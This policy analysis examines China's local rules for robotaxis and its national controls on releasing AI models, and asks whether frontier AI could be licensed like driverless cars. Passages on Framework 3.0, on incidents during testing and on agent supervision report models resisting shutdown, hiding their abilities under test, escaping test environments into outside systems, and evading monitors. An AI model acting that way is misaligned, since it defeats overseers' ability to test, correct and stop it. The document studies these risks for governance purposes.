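Two weeks after the Wuhan outage, three ministries ordered a nationwide "self-inspection and rectification campaign", according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). A freeze on new permits reportedly followed. Central rules also limit what cities can allow. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that from July 2027 the mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 will require an override for switching the system off.

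These measures followed a highly visible failure. No national safety review is known to have followed an earlier incident in July 2024, when several of Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan. Self-inspections also rely partly on the people whose work is being inspected. A gradual rise in minor crashes across ten cities would be much harder to notice than 100 cars stopped on one evening, at least until the planned national platform can combine the cities' data.

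The central government also wants growth. Its industry plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for large-scale use of automated driving by 2030, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. It also includes the goal of making these cars substantially safer than human drivers. Ministries with both aims have more reason to stop a dangerous city than one that is only somewhat more lenient than the rest.

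Cities continued to write new rules during the freeze. On 6 May 2026, Chongqing's economy commission and two other departments issued rules for testing on motorways. Their stated joint aims were to speed up commercialisation and control risks.

### How local requirements compare

The table compares the terms that matter most for driverless taxis. Beijing's distance and staffing figures come from its 2020 rules, which may no longer apply. Shenzhen's come from the 2025 draft of its testing rules. Jiangmen and Xinjiang, a region in the far north-west, brought in new rules in September 2026. Places with "Unknown" entries may still have strict requirements. Wuhan, for example, may impose detailed conditions through individual permits.

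| Place | Prior distance | Cars per safety officer, seat empty | Removing the driver | Fares without a driver | Rescue time | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 30,000 km before tests with the seat empty | One | After tests with an officer | Allowed with a permit | Unknown | Test report with distances; crash rate unknown |
| Shanghai | Unknown | One; up to three with approval | After tests with an officer | Allowed with a permit | Staff sent within 15 minutes, for tests and trial rides | Annual report; no citywide crash total |
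| Wuhan | Unknown | Unknown | Allowed before the outage; conditions unknown | Allowed before the outage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shenzhen | 30,000 km before tests with the seat empty | One | Only on roads the police designate | Allowed with a permit | "Timely", with no set number of minutes | Crash rate unknown |
| Jiangmen | 200,000 km of road tests and 100,000 km of demonstration application before fares | Up to three | With a remote officer | Allowed with a permit | Unknown | Unknown |
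| Xinjiang | 5,000 km before trial rides with a remote officer | Unknown | With a remote officer | Commercial trials allowed | Unknown | Unknown |

The known staffing ratios range from one to three cars per officer, and three is the limit in the Ministry of Transport's national guide. If cities were competing by loosening this ratio, the guide would stop them from going above three. Shanghai and Shenzhen start with a stricter ratio than the guide requires.

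Jiangmen, Xinjiang, Shenzhen's draft and Jining, a city in Shandong province, also use 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road tests as the basic threshold for carrying people or goods, probably because of national rules. Xinjiang raises the distance to 5,000 kilometres when the safety officer is remote. Its officials avoid expressways, long tunnels and crowded areas when they choose roads for trials.

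The long driving distances Jiangmen requires may be easy for a large company to meet, although they seem to contradict the idea that smaller cities must be lenient. An applicant for a paid pilot needs at least 20 test plates or vehicle registrations, which can come from anywhere in China. Twenty cars driving 200 kilometres a day would cover 200,000 kilometres in 50 days. If the city accepts distance driven elsewhere, Baidu or Pony.ai could probably meet the requirement with past driving, while a newcomer could not. A city can therefore set a strict rule and still appeal to the companies it most wants.

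Other parts of Jiangmen's rules are demanding for everyone. Remote officers need at least 40 hours of professional training and 50 hours of practice controlling test cars remotely. Companies must insure passengers for at least two million yuan per seat or person. But a company that qualifies for one kind of activity does not have to apply again for each open area of the city.

The table compares rules, not enforcement. A city that requires 30,000 kilometres and checks the records carefully could be safer than one that requires 200,000 and accepts whatever the company submits.

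### What Shenzhen eased during the freeze

Shenzhen's legislature voted on 25 May 2026 to let Level 4 cars operate without a driver, while new permits were still frozen nationwide. This amendment and the city's draft testing rules ease requirements in several ways, with different effects on safety.

Batch testing mostly removes duplication, because one car is enough to reveal a shared design fault. It does reduce protection against faults in individual cars, but that protection was already small. If one car in 50 is faulty, Shenzhen's sample of one has a 2% chance of including a faulty car, and Xiamen's sample of five has about a 10% chance. An ordinary inspection of every car before it leaves the factory would find such faults more cheaply than repeating the driving test.

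Accepting test results from other cities also does little to weaken safety, because officials can still ask for extra local tests. When a company adds more cars of the same configuration, the working group can set conditions, such as a minimum average distance driven between interventions by the safety officer.

Letting Level 4 cars operate without a driver removes a protection, because a person in the driver's seat can brake when the system misses a cyclist or steer a stalled car out of a fast lane. The amendment relies instead on police-designated roads and the car's own minimal-risk response. Whether these are an adequate substitute depends on how well the cars make themselves safe, and in Wuhan some of them stopped in fast lanes.

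Opening the whole city would expose more people to any remaining fault, but the number depends on rules the city government has not yet written.

Shenzhen's amended regulation still requires manufacturers and sellers, under Article 31, to provide prompt technical support or rescue when a serious fault endangers people or property. Article 60 sets a fine of up to 500,000 yuan for any that fail to set up this service after a warning. A manufacturer that obtains product approval by fraud or bribery faces a fine of up to one million yuan and a three-year ban on new applications.

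It is unclear whether rivalry caused the easing. Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan had already let companies carry passengers without a driver. Shenzhen may have feared losing companies to them, or it may have learned from their trials that the step was manageable. It had begun revising its testing rules in late 2024, well before the outage. A more specific criticism is that lawmakers voted to relax the driver requirement a month before the national safety review ended, so they could not have known its findings. The change took effect only on 1 July, after the review.

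### Where rules became stricter

Shanghai moved in the other direction five months later. Its final measures require a halt after serious crashes and set a 15-minute deadline for sending staff to a stranded car, down from two hours in the draft. If officials had been driven by fear of losing companies, they would have been more likely to relax the deadline after hearing from the industry.

Shanghai might be an exception, because its market is too large for companies to avoid. But smaller cities have tightened their rules too. In October 2026 Jining deleted a clause that envisaged trials of driverless delivery, cleaning and vending vehicles outside the usual number-plate system. In January the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology proposed that companies report crashes to the city every month. Under the proposal, the city could suspend a company's trial for 24 months if the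 company failed to report within 24 hours a crash that killed or seriously injured someone or destroyed a vehicle.

These cases show that not every city is steadily lowering its standards, but competition could still be making cities tighten their rules less than they otherwise would. The Wuhan outage and pressure from the ministries may have pushed standards up while competition held them back.

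### The case for competition

In *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, an article in the Tsinghua China Law Review, Yu, Zhu and Zheng make the opposing argument that rivalry gives cities a reason to write good law early. Local officials, they argue, hesitate to approve any service without clear legal provisions. The first city to give driverless cars a legal status will therefore attract companies, and other cities will then want to follow.

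This kind of competition can improve the law without making it more lenient. Yu and colleagues point out that investors, especially foreign ones, are wary of relying on administrative documents, which officials can easily change and which give little protection in court. A local regulation is more stable, and a company can rely on it in a dispute. Companies ask for this stability. The Star reported that after permits resumed in July 2026, WeRide welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment".

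Yu and colleagues also argue that local mistakes are easier to correct than national ones. Their example is electric bicycles, which Jiangsu and Zhejiang provinces regulated before there was a comprehensive national law. Local governments added protections by requiring registration, listing approved models and banning unauthorised modification.

The article is less convincing about safety when it recommends "relatively lenient regulatory approaches" to attract investment. Critics of competition fear this kind of leniency, and the article offers no crash data to show that it is harmless. Its main evidence is the growth of testing in American states that legislated early. Grants from Baidu and Huawei supported research behind the article, and both companies could benefit from lenient rules. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

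Local trial and error also carries less risk for lawmakers than for road users. Lawmakers can amend a flawed regulation within months, but a car may injure a cyclist before they do.

A failure in one city can also affect others. After the outage in Wuhan, companies reportedly could not add cars in Shenzhen or Beijing either. Wuhan had received most of the benefits of its large fleet, but the freeze affected the whole country. A city that does not bear all the consequences of its own failures will tend to accept too much risk, even if its officials are careful about local safety. This is the strongest reason for a national minimum, above which cities could still compete on speed, clarity and services.

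### What data would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be crash and disruption rates in each city before and after a change in its rules. Simply comparing cities would be misleading, because a car in central Shanghai meets more cyclists than one on a wide suburban road. Researchers would need to adjust the rates for distance driven, type of road, time of day and software version.

A comparison city helps to separate the effect of a rule from general progress. Suppose city A loosens its staffing ratio and city B does not. If A₁ and A₂ are the rates in city A before and after the change, and B₁ and B₂ are those in city B over the same periods, the estimated effect is:

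(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

If long stoppages rose from 20 to 25 per million kilometres in city A, while better software cut them from 20 to 18 in city B, the estimate would be 5 − (−2), or seven extra stoppages per million kilometres. This assumes that the two cities would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is easier to defend if the same company runs the same software in both.

The method works much better for disruptions than for serious crashes. Suppose each city has 100 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day, for a total of 7.3 million kilometres a year, with 20 long stoppages per million kilometres. To detect a 25% increase in stoppages reliably, researchers would need about two years of data before the change and two years after it. If injury crashes were 40 times rarer than long stoppages, detecting the same percentage increase would take 40 times the distance, or 4,000 cars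 in each city over the same four years.

All cities would have to count the same events, and researchers would have to check which companies entered or left after the rule changed. If a city's strict rules made the weakest companies leave, its crash rate would fall even if the remaining companies drove no more safely than before.

Crash rates alone would not show that competition between cities had weakened safety. Researchers could also date every change in local rules and test whether cities loosened theirs soon after a rival did, and whether companies then moved their cars. Most of the rules are public, so researchers could begin studying the changes now.

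Some of the safety data may soon be comparable between cities. A draft that Tianjin published in September 2026 would require assessors to examine a company's crash rate, critical intervention rate and emergency response before the company could run a commercial pilot. If Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen collected the same data and published it by company, outsiders could begin to test whether looser rules have reduced safety.

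## How China now controls the release of AI models

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China normally has to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it launches. The filing formally only puts the service on record, but in practice it works much like a licence. The required tests deal mainly with what a model writes, such as political, discriminatory or obscene content, and barely cover whether it could carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. China has no national AI law yet, and no city is known to run a permit scheme for AI models like those for driverless cars.

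### Whether a company may launch first

Whether a company may launch before the authority has responded is a better guide to how strict a control is than the control's name.

| Control | What the company does | May it launch before the authority responds? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Applies for official permission | No |
| Algorithm filing | Enters details of its algorithm in CAC's online system | Yes, on paper: the deadline is ten working days after launch |
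| Generative AI filing | Submits a safety assessment and other papers on its model | In practice, no |
| Security assessment | Assesses its own service, or hires someone to, and submits a report | Unclear: the report is due before launch, but the rules do not expressly make the company wait for a reply |
| Standard | Meets a list of technical requirements | Yes, unless another rule makes compliance a condition |
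| Regulatory sandbox | Applies to join a supervised trial | No, because officials must first admit it |

The algorithm filing comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and the security assessment from 2018 rules on online services that can shape public opinion. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, applies both requirements to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. That includes almost any chatbot open to the public. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the system as a patchwork of laws, regulations and standards from different bodies, including three overlapping sets of measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other departments.

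Article 17 does not mention a separate filing for the model. CAC added that step when it put the measures into practice, and companies have treated it as a condition of launch from the start. Baidu had offered its chatbot, Ernie Bot, by invitation since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, the same day as several rivals, after officials had cleared the first group of models.

Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a licence through their own rules. This may be why CAC calls the procedure a filing. Xiamen similarly uses the term "self-declaration" for test cars.

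### Launching a public chatbot

If a company in Hangzhou trains its own model and wants to offer it as a free chatbot, it must first test the model. The test uses a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, has been in force since 1 November 2025 and is only recommended. But its introduction lists support for filing as one of its purposes, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

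The company needs three main tools for the assessment:

- A library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for spotting prohibited content.
- A bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, that try to draw risky answers out of the model.
- Two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should not.

It submits these with its safety assessment, its user agreement and its rules for labelling training data, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. The application goes to CAC's provincial office, in this case Zhejiang's. If satisfied, that office passes it to the national administration, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it has put on record. The company must also complete the older algorithm filing.

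By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the generative AI filing, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Another 105 apps and features used a model already on record, for instance through a programming interface, and only had to register with a local CAC office. The Hangzhou company could have taken this route if it had built its chatbot on Alibaba's model. The published figures leave out applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned, so they do not show how hard the filing is to pass.

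Once the chatbot is running, the company must label the content it generates. Measures in force since 1 September 2025 require AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video to carry a mark that people can see or hear, and files to carry a hidden one in their metadata. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the format.

The 2023 measures also give providers duties for as long as the service runs. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must handle complaints, act against users who use its service to break the law, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can order it to suspend its service. Under the 2025 standard, companies should also monitor what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of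 the service, and repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. Unlike Shanghai's rules for robotaxis in demonstration operation, the standard does not require companies to wait for official approval of the update.

### What the tests measure

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern violations of what it calls socialist core values, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two cover badly wrong or useless answers from services in sensitive fields, such as medical information or automatic control.

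To pass, a model must have at least 90% of its sampled answers free of all 31 risks. The questions are designed to provoke bad answers, and the 90% threshold applies to the model's direct output, before any filtering. A pass at 90% therefore doesn't imply that one in ten answers in everyday use will be illegal.

A single pass rate is still a weak check on rare but serious failures. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 20 questions on one of those 14 risks and still score 99%. If it made no other mistakes, it could fail every question on ten of them and pass with exactly 90%. An official would have to look at the results by category to notice.

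The same arithmetic would apply if officials added dangerous capabilities to the list. If help with making biological weapons became a 32nd risk, with 20 questions, a model that gave the help every time could still pass easily, so such a risk would need its own threshold.

The question banks also test whether a model is too cautious. In 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the document that preceded the standard. It required a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and religious beliefs, which a company might otherwise have its model avoid altogether.

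Some requirements go beyond content. Companies have to check the model for hidden backdoors, audit the code they build on, and separate the systems that train a model from those that run it. But ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that the process for training data focuses on content control, with privacy and intellectual property as further concerns. Companies may not, for example, collect training data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

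The 31 risks do not include a model deceiving its testers, copying itself or resisting being switched off. The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, according to the policy database AGORA, and named deception, self-replication, self-modification, and help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of them. The 2025 standard omits the clause on long-term risks.

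The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how far officials could enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release new models. Some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, as is common with technical standards. Universities and state institutes also helped draft it.

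### Internal use, business customers and downloadable weights

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such services. A laboratory could therefore train a model more capable than any on the market and set it to work on its own code without filing anything.

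Since December 2023, national rules have required an institution's own ethics committee to approve certain research before it starts. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including those developing highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health. Ethics review is the only control that can apply before a model exists, but it covers a project's plans rather than what the finished model can do.

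It is harder to tell whether the rules cover models sold to businesses. The 2025 standard counts a company as a provider even if it offers its model only through a programming interface, so selling access that way does not by itself exempt it. The rules depend on whether the service is offered "to the public", which the measures do not define. A bank that buys a model for its analysts is probably using it internally, but if it puts the same model into an app for account holders, it is offering a public service and has to register or file.

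Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit the rules least well because the measures regulate services, and publishing a file is not obviously a service. Anyone who downloads the weights and opens a public chatbot in China must file, but a person who runs the model on a private computer, or a company that uses it abroad, does not have to. For models that run on a user's device, the standard requires users to activate the service through an official channel and the provider to send safety updates when the device is online. A developer can meet these conditions for an app on its own phones but cannot impose them on strangers who have copied the weights.

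Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 600 million downloads, and developers have built more than 170,000 models on them, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw, it could correct its own chatbot the same day, but most downloaded copies would keep the flaw. Chinese developers argue that open weights also help defenders, because security teams can inspect and adapt them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

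### Guidance on losing control

Chinese officials take the more extreme risks seriously. Their fullest treatment so far is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September under CAC's guidance. It describes models that refused an instruction to shut down and disabled the script that would have stopped them, models that hid their abilities once they detected a test, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might advance faster than people can foresee or control.

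The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for research into common principles on catastrophic risks. One appendix covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can judge companies against it. A CAC official could ask the Hangzhou company how it would stop an agent that misbehaved, but it is doubtful that the official could refuse the filing on that ground alone.

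Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained in CCTV News' *What Framework 3.0 focuses on* (2026) that the framework's approach to testing combines a company's own assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who works at CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for how well a model's safeguards hold up. All three are easier to test than whether a model is concealing what it can do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, wrote that safety testing was becoming more difficult and that traditional management methods suited AI poorly.

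Technical standards could turn some of this guidance into requirements. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, but the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and invented answers. By August China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (China Daily, 2026). No mandatory standard is publicly known to limit dangerous capabilities or require a test for loss of control.

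A filing that a company completes before public launch would also come too late to prevent incidents during testing. According to ifeng, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its models had broken into servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during evaluations. Both companies are American, but the same thing could happen in a Chinese laboratory.

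Official warnings about AI have become stronger. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. The essay creates no duty for any company, but officials take cues from the journal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

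### A law still in preparation

As of early November 2026, China had no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, has an article on AI, but the article mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening supervision.

The State Council's legislative plan for 2026, published on 11 May, calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, which would have to pass any such law, was published the same day and is more cautious. Under it, the responsible bodies will research and draft a law, and the committee will take up a bill when circumstances allow. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that this put the AI law in the reserve group of bills.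 In July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on an "AI Law", IT Home reported. Scholars at Zhejiang University released a suggested text in October, but there is no sign of an official draft.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, gave more detail. The government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, write further rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to ifeng, Wang also promised:

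- transition periods and guidance, to make compliance easier for companies
- regulatory sandboxes for particular sectors
- a duty on developers and operators to manage risks and to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities
- regular reviews, so that officials can revise outdated rules

Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the present system if they covered training and internal testing, because they would then apply months before a public launch. A duty to disclose incidents could also bring a breakout during testing to officials' attention. Whether the standards achieve this depends on details that the agency has not given. They have no published text, date or stated penalties, so ifeng's description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive safety frameworks in the world is premature.

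### City trials and pilot zones

A scheme is a regulatory sandbox only if it relaxes a rule. One that relaxes none may be a useful testing ground or a marketing label. The table shows whether the schemes that come closest meet this test.

| Scheme | Rule relaxed | For whom | Who can stop a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation, Article 44 | The need for a Chinese product standard | Makers of low-risk products that meet advanced international standards | The article names nobody |
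| Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation | Penalties for some minor violations | AI companies whose conduct is on an official list | No special procedure known |
| National AI pilot zones | None known for releasing models | Host cities and their companies | Not applicable |
| Nanjing and Hangzhou draft regulations | Not yet clear | Innovative technologies whose risks are uncertain | Not yet clear |
| Sector sandboxes promised in November 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

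Shenzhen has the most concrete provision. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) let companies try out low-risk AI products for which China has no national or local standard. Products that involve national security, the public interest or people's physical safety do not qualify, so the provision would be little use for a powerful general-purpose model. Article 66 requires assessment in advance for high-risk uses. For low- and medium-risk uses, companies disclose information beforehand and officials follow up later. The city government was to write the details separately.

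Shanghai's regulation, in force since October 2022, grades risks similarly and directs departments to explore sandbox supervision. It also lets them list minor violations for which they will warn or advise a company instead of fining it. This relaxes enforcement after a company has broken a rule, but it does not set up a supervised trial. Both regulations predate the 2023 measures, and neither exempts a company from CAC's filing requirement.

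The national AI pilot zones are mainly industrial policy. From 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology approved a series of "new-generation AI innovation and development pilot zones", and MIIT has a separate series for AI applications. Cities in them build computing centres, open public data and find customers for AI products. They may also try out policies, but companies in the zones must complete the same filing as companies elsewhere. Despite the similar name, AI pilot zones have no power comparable to that of Beijing's vehicle pilot zone in Yizhuang, which decides which driverless cars may use its roads.

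More cities and provinces are now writing AI laws. By October 2026, draft regulations in Jiangsu province and in Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, and Guangzhou's was about to have its third, according to Liaowang's *Localities explore the way for AI legislation* (2026). Hangzhou and Guangdong province had asked for public comments. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would allow limited trials of new technologies whose risks are uncertain, which Liaowang describes as writing existing local sandbox practice into law. Wen Yuheng told the magazine that the 2022 laws, written before large models came to public attention, were meant to help the industry get started. The new drafts also include firmer duties. Jiangsu's, for example, would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in medicine, finance and the courts to the people affected.

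Experts in the article expect the national law to draw on these texts, as the 2021 vehicle rules drew on city trials. They also want the central government to settle the largest questions itself, including who is liable when AI causes harm.

Officials already describe sandboxes as a tool China uses. Framework 3.0 has a section on them, and the national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for exploring sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision, in which officials step in once a company crosses a set threshold. But no sandbox is publicly known to have let a company release a general-purpose model without the usual filing. Luo and Hong found in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI* that Chinese research on sandboxes dealt mainly with financial technology. They knew of no earlier study of a sandbox for generative AI, so they set out to design such a sandbox.

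### What cities pay for

Cities subsidise computing for AI developers. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation encourages computing centres to open their capacity so that companies can develop AI more cheaply, and it provides money from the city's investment funds for important parts of the industry. In late 2024 the city announced "training vouchers" worth up to 500 million yuan a year. The vouchers cover up to half the cost of renting computing power to train a large model, to a maximum of 10 million yuan, with a higher share for start-ups. That maximum could cover half of a 20 million yuan contract but only a tenth of a 100 million yuan contract, so the scheme matters much more to small developers than to those training the largest models.

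It is harder to establish whether cities also pay companies for completing CAC's filing. Shenzhen's regulation provides for no such payment, and Liaowang mentions none in describing the new drafts, but a district could offer one in an ordinary subsidy notice. Such a bonus would reward companies for meeting a legal duty and could give local officials a reason to want applications to succeed.

Cities would have less influence over the approval of AI models than they have with driverless cars. A city working group can decide by itself whether a robotaxi may use its streets, but the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) makes the final decision on public chatbots. Hangzhou can offer an AI company cheaper computing than Shenzhen does, but it cannot lower the standard the company's chatbot must meet.

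## Could frontier AI be licensed like driverless cars?

There is little public evidence that China will license frontier AI like driverless cars. Whether it should depends on how the AI is used. The approach would work fairly well for an AI service that runs on its developer's servers and does one kind of job for known users. It would work badly for a model that staff use inside the company before release, and hardly at all for one that anyone can download.

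### Chinese comparisons of cars and AI

Chinese scholars have drawn on driverless cars when writing about AI in general. Xu (2026), in *Experimentalist Governance*, presents vehicle test zones as a leading example of a method in which officials try a rule on a small scale, assess the results, revise it and try again. In Xu's account, the zones have local liability laws and safety measures such as speed caps and safety officers, and they provide lessons for national lawmakers. For high-risk uses of AI in any field, Xu recommends small trials with real-time monitoring. Officials would expand a trial once the risks were under control and act immediately if a serious danger appeared. This resembles the pilot zones, but Xu does not propose licences for frontier models.

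*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses driverless cars and finance as case studies. It recommends that China build its AI law in phases, using local experiments and gradually adding national standards. The comparison is about how China makes law, and the paper does not suggest that AI models should earn permits as cars do.

In *China's AI Legislation* (2026), Sun Xiaoxia, who heads a digital law institute at Zhejiang University, argues that AI systems used in driving, medicine and the military must meet hard safety standards for both their ability to act and their judgement. Sun's scheme sorts AI by field of use, so a general-purpose model that can work in all of these fields has no obvious place in it.

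Official texts make a weaker connection. The explanation published with Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation cites an October 2020 central plan for the city to lead in several new fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles. It also describes the regulation as using the special economic zone's lawmaking power for trials in AI, according to the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress. In a 2025 study of driverless-car policy, CCID, a think tank under MIIT, called autonomous driving a "super agent" of AI, but it was describing the technology, not its regulation.

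No Chinese official is publicly known to have proposed licensing frontier models through a system like the pilot zones, so the idea is an analyst's inference.

### Whether China will do it

Chinese scholars have proposed licences for some kinds of AI, but based on a national list rather than city trials. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) would require permits for AI activities on a "negative list" and set up a national AI office, according to Webster's summary in *Forum* (2023). According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the second version combined the list with a filing system. Its drafters included government advisers on AI legislation.

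A rival text, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), emphasizes supervising "critical AI". Neither draft is official.

Proposals for AI sandboxes are aimed at a different group of companies. Luo and Hong would favour small companies, which rules out most frontier developers. Companies would apply, run a trial and then leave the sandbox, with exemptions limited by time, use and type of user. Luo and Hong also want the sandbox to rest on a national AI law or a decision by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, but China has neither yet. *From Static to Agile* (Lü, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine countries, found that the legal powers and limits of AI sandboxes are unsettled elsewhere too.

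The most relevant official step so far concerns AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator (CAC) and two other authorities issued guidance that ties the level of oversight to an agent's use and risks, according to MLex's *China unveils first national framework for AI agents with tiered oversight* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes the guidance as significant because earlier rules had focused on generative AI, filing, content and data. The oversight tiers could one day become permit stages, though there is no sign of such a plan.

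The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association has also drafted a voluntary standard for grading AI agents, *Artificial intelligence—Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026). No public evidence shows that the drafters based the grades on the numbered levels of driving automation, though the two may look similar.

China does not always respond to a risky technology with staged permits. In finance, for example, robo-advisers, which recommend investments automatically, spread from 2014 under lax rules. Wang and colleagues report that after frequent failures, regulators shut down nearly all those run by independent companies and strictly limited those run by banks.

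If China does license frontier AI, it seems more likely to use a national list of activities that need a permit than a system of city permits. CAC already makes the final decision on public chatbots and has no evident reason to hand that decision to cities.

### Limited areas and staged exposure

A vehicle permit limits a car to conditions its engineers have prepared for. In the first Level 3 trials, one model may drive itself at up to 80 kilometres an hour in a single lane of certain Beijing expressways, and the other at up to 50 in congested traffic in Chongqing, according to Huanqiu (2025), the Chinese-language site of Global Times.

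The equivalent for AI would be a limit on users, tasks and tools. Xu reports that in Shenzhen's Luohu hospital group, AI questions patients before appointments, suggests diagnoses and writes records, but a doctor makes the final judgement. Officials could license such a system for those tasks in those hospitals without assessing everything the underlying model can do.

The limit holds only while the company controls the software. A driverless taxi can only drive, but a model that drafts medical records may also be able to write malware for someone who gets round its restrictions. A geographical limit is even weaker. Even if a company admitted only users in Shenzhen, an agent working for one of them could still send money to Harbin or attack a server in Wuhan.

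AI services can also expand much faster than robotaxi fleets. A robotaxi company has to buy every car it adds, whereas an AI company with enough computing power can go from 100 users to ten million in days. Ma Jun of Global Times (2026) reported that during a promotion in February 2026, when people could tell Alibaba's Qwen agent to order milk tea for them, demand at one point crashed its servers. Officials who wanted a gradual release would have to cap the number of users beforehand.

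The same speed makes evidence easier to collect. If 100 users each make five payments a day through an agent, they complete 15,000 in 30 days. If none goes wrong, the calculation used earlier for test mileage puts the error rate below about one in 5,000. With 10,000 users over 60 days, they would make three million payments, and having no errors would suggest a rate below one in a million.

Such figures are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because criminals gain little from attacking a trial with 100 small accounts and may wait for the full release. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, a problem that CAC's guidance describes.

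### Supervision and event records

Shanghai's default is one remote safety officer per driverless car, but a popular AI service could not afford equivalent supervision. If a person needed one minute to check each payment, 100 users making five payments a day would keep one supervisor busy for a little over eight hours a day. Ten thousand users would need about 100 supervisors, and ten million about 100,000.

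A company could instead ask users to approve each payment. But people who have approved 50 correct payments may stop reading before they reach a wrong one. Automated monitoring takes less human effort, though a monitor built on the same model as the agent might miss the same tricks the agent does.

A minimal-risk response is easier for an agent than for a car. If an agent loses its connection before paying a bill, it can usually wait, whereas a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard. The exception is a half-finished task. An agent that has sold a user's shares but not yet paid the tax bill leaves the user worse off than if it had never started.

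Records are also easy to create, since the company can log every instruction the agent receives and every action it takes. Knowing which entries matter is much harder. A car crash leaves damage and usually a witness, but if a model helps someone write malware, the log may contain an ordinary-looking request for code, and the victim may notice nothing for months.

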